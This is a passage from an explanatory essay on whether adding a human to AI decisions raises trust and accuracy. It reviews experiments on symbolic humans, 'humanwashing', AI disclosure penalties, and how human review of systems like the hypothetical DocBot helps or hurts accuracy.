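False hope of an appeal is a more specific harm. The driver relaxes on seeing a clerk, expects her to listen, then finds out she can't do anything. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch, since the human calms people without offering a remedy. It could be worse than having no human, because someone refused by a machine at least knows to look elsewhere.

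Symbolic humans can also confuse public debate. If citizens see clerks in a benefits office, they may not realise that the office has automated its decisions, so they can't discuss whether it should have. Even those who know something is wrong may disagree about whether to give the clerks real power or have the office say openly that a machine decides.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a current version of this complaint in *Humanwashing*. "Humanwashing" is their word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes an AI system look good by mentioning a human without disclosing what the human does. They blame the phrase "human in the loop", which mixes up two kinds of loop. When colleagues keep an employee in the loop, they give her information but don't normally expect her to act on it. An engineer in a control loop receives information from a machine and sends instructions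 back. A hospital could truthfully say a doctor is in the loop because she receives a copy of every plan, and patients would imagine she controls the plans.

Companies can also have legal reasons to do this. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies an incentive to say that their systems involved a human.

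Their advice is to ask what effect the human has on the decision, and to suspect humanwashing if none is evident. This test seems slightly too strict, because it would also flag a nurse who kindly explains an automated decision and never pretends to have made it. The Connecticut clerk is objectionable mostly because the driver misunderstands her role. She could avoid this by saying at once that she can't change the decision and telling the driver where to appeal. Whether people would still find her reassuring depends on why they like seeing a human.

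### Three kinds of familiarity

In-Mind's only source for the claim that symbolic humans make AI feel familiar is *Strange Loops*, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue from examples rather than experiments. "Familiar" could also mean several things:

- Mere exposure: people tend to like something more after they have met it often, an effect that the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968. Patients have met many doctors, so they may feel at ease with one.
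- Status quo bias: people prefer an existing arrangement to a change, even when the change would be an improvement. If doctors have always handed out treatment plans, taking them away may feel like a loss.
- Recognising a ritual: people know how a consultation goes, including when to speak and what to ask, so a process that looks like one is less confusing.

These explanations predict different things. If mere exposure is responsible, the preference for a human should fade as people spend more time with AI. If people are attached to the status quo, the preference should fade or even reverse where AI has become the normal choice. And if people want the ritual, keeping the outward form of a consultation should help somewhat even without a human.

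### Does meeting AI more often help?

The evidence on exposure is about exposure to AI rather than to humans, and most of it is correlational. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) used representative surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People who knew more about AI and similar technologies were more supportive of self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery and autonomous cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. Using AI may have made them like it, or they may have used it because they already did.

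Familiarity with the task sometimes had the opposite effect. People were less supportive of AI that would take over something they were used to doing themselves, but those who used ride-sharing apps were more positive about self-driving cars. Horowitz and colleagues argue that these passengers have already given up control by delegating the driving to a stranger, so they only have to decide whether to trust the machine. The same reasoning would apply to patients, who rarely treat themselves. It suggests that people care about what a technology would change for them, not only how often they have seen it.

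The study in which people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks is better evidence, since the researchers assigned the topics. Those who discussed personal matters became more willing to choose AI for such conversations. But they also learned how good its replies were, so the change wasn't due to mere exposure, which is supposed to work even if people learn nothing useful. Even a strong exposure effect for AI wouldn't show that a powerless doctor helps, because people's liking for the doctor would still have to carry over to a decision she didn't make.

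### Would people prefer an algorithm if it were normal?

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated status quo bias in the 1980s with 486 students, and a recent replication found strong support for it in three of four scenarios, according to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025).

People also tend to stick with whichever decision-maker they get first. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a survey of about 4,000 people by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch. Participants imagined a decision about a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned them a human or an algorithm, described both, and let them switch. Of those who started with a human, 58% kept the human. Of those who started with an algorithm,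 62% kept it and 38% switched to a human.

A difference of 20 percentage points is large for something so arbitrary, but people didn't always keep their first decision-maker. When the human made many errors and the algorithm few, 72% of those who had been given the human switched. Some participants may also have taken the default as a recommendation.

*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested the effect of what is normal in a whole field, which is closer to the worry about doctors. In the first of its two studies, 594 Americans read about a college that had to identify applicants who were unlikely to graduate. Some participants read that human admissions officers were the conventional choice, and others that algorithms were. Either an officer or an algorithm then took a test and missed 16 of 30 students who had failed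 to graduate. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistake was and how much it concerned them, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

| Who made the mistake | Humans are conventional | Algorithms are conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Human officer | 4.23 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| Extra harshness towards the algorithm | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Making algorithms the convention removed about 60% of the extra harshness towards them, mostly because people judged the officer's mistake clearly more harshly. They judged the algorithm's mistake only slightly more mildly. Humans may therefore owe some of their good reputation to being the usual choice. Across both studies, the effect on recommendations for the future was particularly strong, and when algorithms were the convention, participants were even biased against humans who made errors.

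This is the best evidence that the existing arrangement shapes how people judge AI decisions, but it doesn't show that they favor the arrangement purely out of habit. Participants read that the conventional method had been in use for ten years, that 85% of the field used it, and that the system depended on it. They could reasonably have concluded from the first two facts that the method works. Tariq and colleagues also compared an algorithm with a human who made the decision, so they didn't test a purely symbolic human. If their result carries over, a powerless doctor might reassure patients by making the hospital's procedure look unchanged. She should then become less reassuring as automated treatment plans become normal.

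### Is it enough to look human?

Researchers can test whether people respond to the form of a human process by giving a machine a human manner. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) ran ten studies on how customers react when a human or an algorithm decides on their applications, such as those for loans or memberships. Customers whose applications were accepted thought better of the company if a human had made the decision. The researchers' MIT Sloan Management Review article, *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, reports that customers also reacted better to a humanlike algorithm called "Sam" than to an ordinary one.

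"Sam" is a skeuomorph like the shutter sound, since it keeps some of the old form without the old mechanism. But the result may have little to do with familiarity. Yalcin and colleagues think customers prefer a human's approval because they can more easily take credit for it, whereas an algorithm seems to reduce them to numbers. A name could make an algorithm's approval feel more like a compliment.

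*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) finds that a humanlike design makes people see an AI as more human, but that its effects on trust differ around the world. Trust was measured partly with a game in which participants received 100 points, worth money, and chose how many to send to the AI, which got three times that number and decided how many to return. The differences suggest that familiarity with humans alone doesn't explain why a human manner builds trust, because then it should work in most places.

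Whether a decision-maker is human may matter more than what that human is like. McGuire and De Cremer (2023), in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, compared reactions to a moral decision made by an algorithm, by a human leader or by a human leader known to be humble. Participants found the algorithm's decision less fair, trustworthy and legitimate than either leader's, and the humble leader did not do significantly better than the one they knew nothing about. McGuire and De Cremer call this a "mere human effect", but the study does not show that any human would do, because both leaders made the decision themselves and humility is only one of many qualities that people might look for.

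Yalcin and colleagues found little benefit from having a human present who did not make the decision. Customers whose application an algorithm had accepted reacted about as coolly whether or not they learned that an employee monitored the algorithm (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022). Bank employees are familiar figures, so this is evidence against the idea that familiarity alone has much effect. However, these customers only read about the employee, and meeting one across a desk might have felt much more like the usual way of getting a loan.

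### An experiment that would isolate familiarity

None of these experiments isolates the familiarity of a symbolic human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's powerless officer comes close, but they had no version without a human for comparison. A better experiment would give everyone the same decision, such as a refused housing benefit, in the same words and after the same wait, and change only who delivers it:

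- No human: the applicant reads the decision on a screen.
- A powerless human: an employee reads out the decision, and participants learn that she can't change it or pass on objections. A test question checks that they have understood this.
- A human with unstated power: the same employee reads out the same decision, and the description doesn't mention her authority.

Suppose average trust on a seven-point scale were 3.0 without a human, 3.2 with the powerless employee and 3.9 with the employee whose power is unstated (these numbers are invented). Her presence alone would then add 0.2 points, and people's assumptions about her power another 0.7. Those assumptions could well overstate her power. Yalcin and colleagues found that customers who didn't know who had made a decision reacted as if a human had, although people may be less likely to assume a human decided now that companies use AI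 so widely.

The 0.2 points wouldn't necessarily come from familiarity, because an employee who reads out a refusal may also seem polite or sympathetic. To test this, researchers could use Tariq and colleagues' method and tell half of the participants that employees have delivered these decisions for many years, and the other half that the office has only just introduced them. The employee should help in both groups if politeness explains the effect, but mainly in the first if she helps only because her role is customary. Another group could go through the old ritual without an employee, taking a numbered ticket to a counter and getting a stamped letter from a machine.

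The experiment would need about 940 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, if ratings vary about as much as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed theirs would. Researchers could also measure trust again after participants object to the refusal and the employee tells them she can't do anything about it. If Brennan-Marquez and colleagues are right about false hope, trust should fall furthest among the people who hadn't already learned that she was powerless.

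## When does adding a human fail to raise trust, or lower it?

Whether a human seems to help depends partly on what people compare the arrangement with. A patient who expected only DocBot may be relieved that a doctor at BetterTogether checks the plan, while one who expected an ordinary doctor may wonder why this one needs a computer. People may welcome adding a doctor to DocBot but dislike adding DocBot to a doctor, even though both changes create the same hospital.

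An experiment that compares BetterTogether only with AutoMedica can therefore make the human look valuable without revealing that people would rather have a doctor who doesn't use AI. Chen and Cui's participants, for example, trusted a doctor most when she didn't use AI. Researchers need to test a human alone, an AI alone, and both together to see how the combination compares with each.

### Identical medical advice under three labels

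*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, by Reis, Reis and Kunde, reports two studies in which 2,280 people read short online exchanges between a patient and a source of medical advice. The patient asked about a colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux or giving up smoking. Everyone read the same answers, but the stated source was a doctor, an AI or both.

In the first study, people rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the AI's by 0.28 standard deviations, and more reliable than the joint advice by 0.29. They also rated the doctor's advice as more empathetic, by 0.27 and 0.26 respectively. The joint advice and the AI's advice did not differ detectably on either measure, and the label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand. The second study, whose sample matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity,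 produced the same pattern. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice if AI had played any part, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

These effects are small, but adding a doctor to the AI did not measurably reduce them. With 350 people per label, the first study could have missed a benefit of up to about 0.15 standard deviations. Even a benefit that large would have closed only half of the gap.

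A vague label can't be the whole explanation. To stay in the second study's analysis, participants had to remember the source, and the correct answer for the joint version was "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". They knew that a doctor had worked on the advice. But the wording makes the chatbot the author and the doctor an editor, and people may have pictured somebody skimming through a long queue of answers. (It was also the most accurate of the three labels, since ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a doctor had edited and checked it.)

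At the end of the second study, people could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice, and here the penalty didn't appear. When the source was a doctor, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% when it was AI and 22.9% when it was both. These differences could easily be due to chance. But people can save a link out of curiosity without trusting the advice enough to follow it.

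### Doctors and professors who say they use AI

People can trust a doctor less for using AI, even if she uses it only for administration. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. The advertisement either didn't mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table shows the average ratings on five-point scales.

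| AI use in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use lowered every rating, and the differences between the kinds could be due to chance. Fear of a wrong diagnosis can't fully explain this, because ratings also fell when the AI only booked appointments. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may worry about doctors relying too much on AI, less contact with their doctor, data protection or higher costs. Mentioning AI in an advertisement also makes it look like a selling point, which may seem odd when it is a family doctor's office software. Patients might care less if they heard about it in passing.

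People also trust other professionals less when they learn that those professionals use AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports on 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after they disclosed AI use. Trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often, and it fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use. OBHDP (2025), in *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, a summary from the journal that published the research, reports that it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

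Schilke and Reimann tried softer disclosures of AI use, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output, and trust still declined. A human review may convince students that their grades are right, but it doesn't give them the professor they expected to read their essays.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann propose that disclosing AI use first makes a person's way of working seem unusual, which then leads others to doubt the person's commitment to the job and their authenticity, meaning whether the work still reflects their own judgement. An experiment with short descriptions supported this sequence. Schilke and Reimann also asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants, and 76 objected. One complained that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology", and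 another that she was "taking the easy route".

These comments show that some people care about effort as well as accuracy. They are weaker evidence that people object because AI use is unusual. Many people said it wasn't common practice, but the researchers had asked them how the manager's behaviour might violate what people see as "common practice". If the penalty does arise because AI use is unusual, it should fade as AI becomes a normal part of work. Frequent users of AI also reacted badly, which suggests that this may take a while.

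A brief disclosure may do less damage. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a 2026 experiment on news, found that readers' trust declined only when the disclosure described the use of AI in detail, although even a one-line disclosure made them check sources more often. The experiment had 40 participants, so it can't show that short disclosures are harmless. But it suggests that describing a human's role precisely could lower trust, because the same text has to describe the AI's role too.

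### When supervised AI seems worse than AI alone

In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?*, published in September 2026, adding a human made the AI look worse, which didn't happen in the medical experiments. The first of the paper's two experiments put four source labels on the same investment report. The AI supervised by a human scored lower on credibility than the human, the "black-box" AI, whose workings are hidden, and the "glass-box" AI, whose workings are open to view.

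The source had only small effects on credibility, so the supervised AI wasn't far behind, and it had no effect on how people invested. The result is still striking because companies and regulators treat human oversight as a way to build trust, yet people found the supervised AI no more credible than one described without a supervisor.

The second experiment helps explain this. The researchers separated five things that a human in the loop might signal to a reader, and used mediation analysis to test which linked the source to credibility. The most important was clearly the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it", which they call perceived oversight adequacy.

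To hold that belief, readers have to think that someone reviewed this particular report, knew enough to find mistakes, and finished before the report went out. "Human-supervised" doesn't mean any of this is true. A supervisor might watch the AI's average performance for months without opening a single report. The word could even lower trust in the AI, since people usually supervise trainees and machines they don't fully trust. If this is right, the label reminded readers that the AI could be wrong without convincing them that anybody had checked.

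As with any mediation analysis, the causation could be reversed, and readers may have assumed the review was competent because they found the report convincing. A stronger test would be to tell some readers that a qualified analyst had recalculated every figure and corrected two of them.

A licensed doctor who revises advice before the patient sees it seems to meet all the conditions, yet people in the medical experiments rated the revised advice no higher than the AI's own. They may not have believed that the doctor checked it carefully, much as most people in the Reuters Institute's survey doubted that journalists regularly check what an AI writes. Or a competent review may be enough for an investment report but not for medical advice, where people also expect the doctor to know the patient.

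Readers could judge the report for themselves, so it isn't surprising that the label had small effects and didn't change investments. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible if it came from a nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. An applicant who gets a one-line refusal has nothing comparable to judge, so the source could matter more in decisions about people than in these experiments.

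### Financial advisors with and without AI

Human involvement does help in some research on financial advice. In the bank experiment reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), real customers followed advice from a human working with AI more than advice from AI alone. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) tested investment suggestions from a human, an AI or a human using an AI tool. People advised by a human using the tool followed the suggestion most closely, deviating from it 9% less than people advised by a human alone and 6% less than people advised by an AI alone.

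In the second of these experiments, the combination did better than either the human or the AI alone, so using AI doesn't always lower trust in a human. How the combination was described may be part of the reason, since a human who uses a tool is still the advisor, whereas a supervised AI has written the report itself.

However, presenting AI as an expert's tool doesn't reliably help. Verdickt (2024), in *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, asked 3,600 Americans to imagine getting stock market advice from human experts, from AI, or from humans working with AI. Trust depended on who the participants were and what they knew about AI. Overall, investors found an analyst's forecast less credible if the analyst had used AI, so they adjusted their expectations less in response. Perhaps people see AI as a useful extra in a personal investment suggestion but as a shortcut in a forecast that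 an analyst is paid to make.

### When the AI corrects the human

People might think better of a human and an AI working together if they saw one catch the other's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence*, tested this with the roles reversed, so that the AI checked the human. The 157 participants played students who planned their courses with an academic advisor. Some of them picked a course that broke the rules, and the advisor failed to notice at first. Then one of three things happened:

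- The advisor found the problem in a rule book, without any AI.
- The advisor asked an AI to check the choice, and the AI found the problem.
- An AI that monitored the conversation flagged the problem by itself.

Every student ended up with a correct schedule, but those who had seen a mistake thought the advisor was less expert, less principled and less well-meaning, and were less likely to want the same advisor again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. Whether the AI stepped in by itself or at the advisor's request made no detectable difference.

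Kim and colleagues think a correction shows people both that the process can recover from mistakes and that the advisor made one. People apparently noticed the mistake more. Trust fell least when the AI monitored the conversation by itself, which would fit the idea that people lose less trust when there is a system to catch mistakes, but this difference could be due to chance.

If people react the same way when a human corrects an AI, BetterTogether has a problem. Patients can't know that its doctors catch errors unless somebody tells them, and each example would also show them that DocBot makes errors. But patients might react differently, because they expect a doctor to check DocBot, whereas students expect an advisor to know the rules.

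Students trusted the advisor about equally with and without AI, whereas doctors who advertise AI face a penalty. The two results may be compatible, because only 48 participants had an advisor without AI, too few to detect a difference as small as the one between the advertisements. The AI was also always right when it stepped in, so participants had no reason to blame the advisor for trusting it.

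### When people would rather not have the human

So far, the human has been someone people would trust without an AI. But people may also want a machine because they distrust the humans who would otherwise decide. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated police officers no better than an algorithm, and Horvath and colleagues' participants saw no benefit in giving humans a larger share of the decision when officials had wide discretion over parking permits.

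Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested whether it matters who the humans are. They started from the theory that citizens like public services better when the staff share their background. In a survey experiment, Black participants who were told that a police agency lacked this kind of representation rated automated decisions higher, relative to decisions by police officers, on both fairness and preference. They found no evidence of the same effect among white participants.

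The task may be as ordinary as traffic enforcement. *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper on the same theory, describes a mock news story about an intersection where drivers keep running the red light and causing accidents. The city is considering using either a camera or a police officer to catch the offenders, and the experiment tests which one people prefer.

Suppose the city chose the camera but had an officer review each photo and decide which drivers to fine. This is advisory control, which did best in several earlier experiments. A Black driver who fears biased policing could see it as worse than the camera alone, because it brings back the discretion that the camera removed. That driver might prefer a symbolic officer who can only explain the fine over one who can cancel it. Miller and Keiser compared machines against officers, and nobody seems to have tested the two working together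 in this way. The city could also hire a more representative police force, which might make people more comfortable with an officer's judgement.

A camera's results can be unequal even if people prefer it to an officer. Streetsblog SF's *Speed Cameras and Racial Justice* (2022) reports that 38% of Chicago's speed camera tickets went to people in majority-Black ZIP codes, which have 27% of the city's population, although the cameras weren't concentrated there. Someone who knows this may see less difference between a camera and an officer. But cameras may get more support if their advocates present them as a way to reduce racial profiling, according to *red light camera*, a page of research news from Rutgers University.

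People don't always rate decisions by experts such as editors, doctors and judges above those by AI either. *In AI we trust?* (2020) reports a survey experiment on media, health and court decisions with a national sample of 958 people. Participants worried about the risks of automated decisions in general and had mixed opinions about their fairness. Yet they often rated specific AI decisions as highly as those by human experts, or higher. If people already see an AI decision as equal to an expert's, adding an expert may not raise their trust. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and people's opinions of AI and experts may have changed since.

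Critics of university admissions algorithms mostly worry that they reproduce biases in their training data, as Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2021) point out in *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*. This focus makes it easy to miss how applicants compare the algorithm with an admissions officer. An applicant who shares the critics' worry may still expect the officer to be more biased, and would be worried if one were added. Adding an officer would reassure an applicant who trusts the officer to notice what an unusual application leaves unstated.

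### What separates the good results from the bad?

The table covers five experiments that each tested AI alone, a human alone, and both together. The last two columns show how the combination compared with each one alone.

| Experiment | What the human does | Against AI | Against a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | Makes the final decision after the machine's recommendation | Fairer | About as fair |
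| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, high involvement | Always does a separate analysis and decides | Fairer | Fairer |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Gives advice with the help of an AI tool | Followed more closely | Followed more closely |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | Revises a chatbot's advice | No detectable difference | Less reliable and empathic |
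| *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* | Supervises the AI behind a report | Slightly less credible | Slightly less credible |

In the first three experiments, the human is in charge and the AI helps, while in the last two the AI does the work and the human checks it. This difference fits earlier evidence that people value advisory control more than supervisory control. It also fits the null result of the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, where a human handled only the cases the AI was unsure about. The pattern suggests that the human's title matters less than who seems to have done the thinking.

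However, putting a human in charge of the AI isn't enough to earn as much trust as a human working without AI. The doctors in the advertisements were in charge and still lost trust. People may care whether the AI adds to the human's work or replaces part of it. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's high-involvement version, the officer clearly used the algorithm in addition to their own analysis. An advertisement that mentions AI leaves patients to wonder whether it has replaced some of the doctor's work.

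These explanations are fairly speculative because they come from comparing experiments that also differ in their countries, tasks and questions. Researchers could test them by describing the same diagnosis in different ways. Some participants would read that a doctor examined a scan and then asked an AI for a second opinion, and others that the AI examined it first and the doctor then approved the result. In a third version, the doctor would examine the scan without seeing the AI's answer and then compare the two. Comparing participants' ratings of these versions with ratings of a doctor alone and an AI alone would show whether people want the human to go first, to do the full job, or only to sign off. The researchers should also ask beforehand how much participants trust doctors, because a bigger role for the doctor could make the diagnosis less convincing to those who don't.

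## Is the extra trust deserved?

A patient who trusts BetterTogether more than AutoMedica usually expects the doctor there to do something for her. She may expect better treatment plans, which we can check against research on accuracy. That research is mostly discouraging. But if she expects someone to hear her objections, we can't tell from accuracy figures whether she is right.

### When does a doctor's review make DocBot more accurate?

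Suppose DocBot and the doctor each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. DocBot is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%. In-Mind uses these hypothetical figures to examine how often doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when DocBot is wrong. The cases then divide like this:

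| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **DocBot right** | 72% | 18% |
| **DocBot wrong** | 8% | 2% |

The doctor can only improve on DocBot in the 8% of cases where she alone is right, and can only do damage in the 18% where DocBot alone is right. Let $p$ be the share of the 8% in which she overrides DocBot, and $q$ the share of the 18% in which she does so. The accuracy of the two together is

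$0.90 + 0.08p - 0.18q$

Her review therefore helps only if $p$ is more than 2.25 times $q$.

| What the doctor does | $p$ | $q$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Always follows her own judgement | 1 | 1 | 80.0% |
| Tosses a coin when she disagrees | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85.0% |
| Has some sense of when DocBot is wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 87.6% |
| Has a good sense of when DocBot is wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 91.2% |
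| Always knows who is right | 1 | 0 | 98.0% |

The doctor in the fourth row is better than chance at choosing when to override DocBot, but she still makes the hospital less accurate because, for every 1,000 patients, she corrects 48 of DocBot's mistakes and adds 72 of her own. If the hospital publicised only the 48 corrections, she could look indispensable.

The doctor's job gets harder as DocBot improves. If DocBot were right in 95% of cases, $p$ would have to be 4.75 times $q$, and at 99% it would have to be about 25 times $q$. Assuming that their errors are independent is also generous, because some cases are hard for everyone. If both were wrong in 6% of cases instead of 2%, the doctor would be right and DocBot wrong in only 4%, and $p$ would have to be 3.5 times $q$. But a doctor who has examined the patient may know things that DocBot doesn't, which would help her spot its mistakes.

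In the formal model from *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), a person and an aid can likewise do considerably worse together than the better of the two would alone. This can happen when one is much better than the other and the person trusts the aid slightly too much or too little. The risk doesn't arise when the two are about equally good.

### Do humans improve on AI in experiments?

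*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

The results depended heavily on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. When the humans did, combining them with the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Adding humans to an AI that was better alone lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement that tends to reassure people most.

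In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but more accurate than either alone at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

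The evidence supports a patient who expects better plans at BetterTogether than at a hospital that doesn't use AI. It supports her in expecting better plans than at AutoMedica only if doctors are better than DocBot at the task, and hospitals have less reason to buy DocBot if it is worse than their doctors.

The experiments in that meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports an October 2026 meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents found the studies and extracted the results. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain. Many of the models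 must be out of date by now, since the meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. It would probably be harder for a human to improve the accuracy of newer models.

People and AI did better where they split the work. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a doctor who reviews every plan might help patients more if she instead examined them and gave DocBot better information.

### Why do people make good advice worse?

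*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. The 292 participants, mostly students at ETH Zurich, used short profiles of American pupils to predict how each had ranked on a mathematics test. They could choose to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

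The experiment put participants in the role of the human in the loop, so it measures whether people want to use an algorithm, not whether they trust a decision that someone else makes about them. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its estimate and 73% of the time when they could.

Letting participants adjust the estimates slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 percentile points to 18.0. Participants were also a poor safeguard against large errors. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than those with smaller errors (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts.

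The test was rather harsh on the participants, though. They saw only the profile given to the model, so they had little chance of knowing when a pupil had done unusually well. They weren't teachers and got no feedback. A doctor who can ask a patient questions is in a much better position. The loss of accuracy in the experiment was also small.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives several reasons why even experts make a reliable AI's decisions worse. It draws on a 2025 paper by the psychologist Tobias Rieger and co-authors on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to poor performance. People want to feel useful, especially if they are responsible for the result, so approving everything feels wrong. They also underestimate the AI's accuracy, even after seeing the figures, and tend to trust human judgement more. Radiologists and baggage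 screeners show the same pattern.

Doctors' wish to be useful poses a problem for BetterTogether. A conscientious doctor who wants to earn her patients' trust may override DocBot more often than a lazy doctor does. Patients would prefer the conscientious doctor even if the lazy doctor's plans were more accurate.

People can also trust AI too much. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. In the DocBot example, a doctor who gives in to DocBot has a low $p$, and one who resists good advice has a high $q$. Telling doctors to be more sceptical will tend to raise both. Review improves only if doctors get better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

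Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a detectable difference on average, although stating confidence, perhaps as "low", "medium" or "high", is one suggested remedy. In their newer meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, so they may be more useful with generative AI.

### What if the AI is far ahead of the doctor?

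Some diagnostic systems now have a much larger lead than DocBot's ten points. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The 21 doctors in the comparison scored 19.9%, but they had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out.

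Microsoft's follow-up, published in *Science* in October 2026, was fairer to the doctors because it gave them reference materials. The doctors were right in 36% of the very hard cases and the AI in 83%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In more typical emergency cases, the doctors were right in 47% and the AI in 80%.

We can use these figures to estimate how discerning a reviewing doctor would have to be. If errors are independent and she replaces the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever she overrides it, $p$ would have to be about 4.5 times $q$ in the emergency cases and nearly 9 times $q$ in the very hard ones. Few people are likely to be that good at knowing when they are right.

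However, the cases were simulated, and the doctors were generalists who would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. They also couldn't look at a patient and notice something nobody had written down. The study compared doctors with the AI rather than testing what the two could do together, so the multiples are only a rough guide.

### When do humans catch mistakes?

The best evidence for human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home or reported again. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation when the predicted risk of removal was highest.

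Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a miscalculated score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether workers noticed. Workers followed the tool's recommendation less often when the score was miscalculated, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval.

Unlike the students in Zurich, these workers were professionals and had information that the faulty tool lacked. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. The tool had also malfunctioned, rather than just made an ordinary wrong prediction. Humans may be fairly good at noticing when a tool is missing half of someone's file, but poor at improving on its predictions when it has the whole file.

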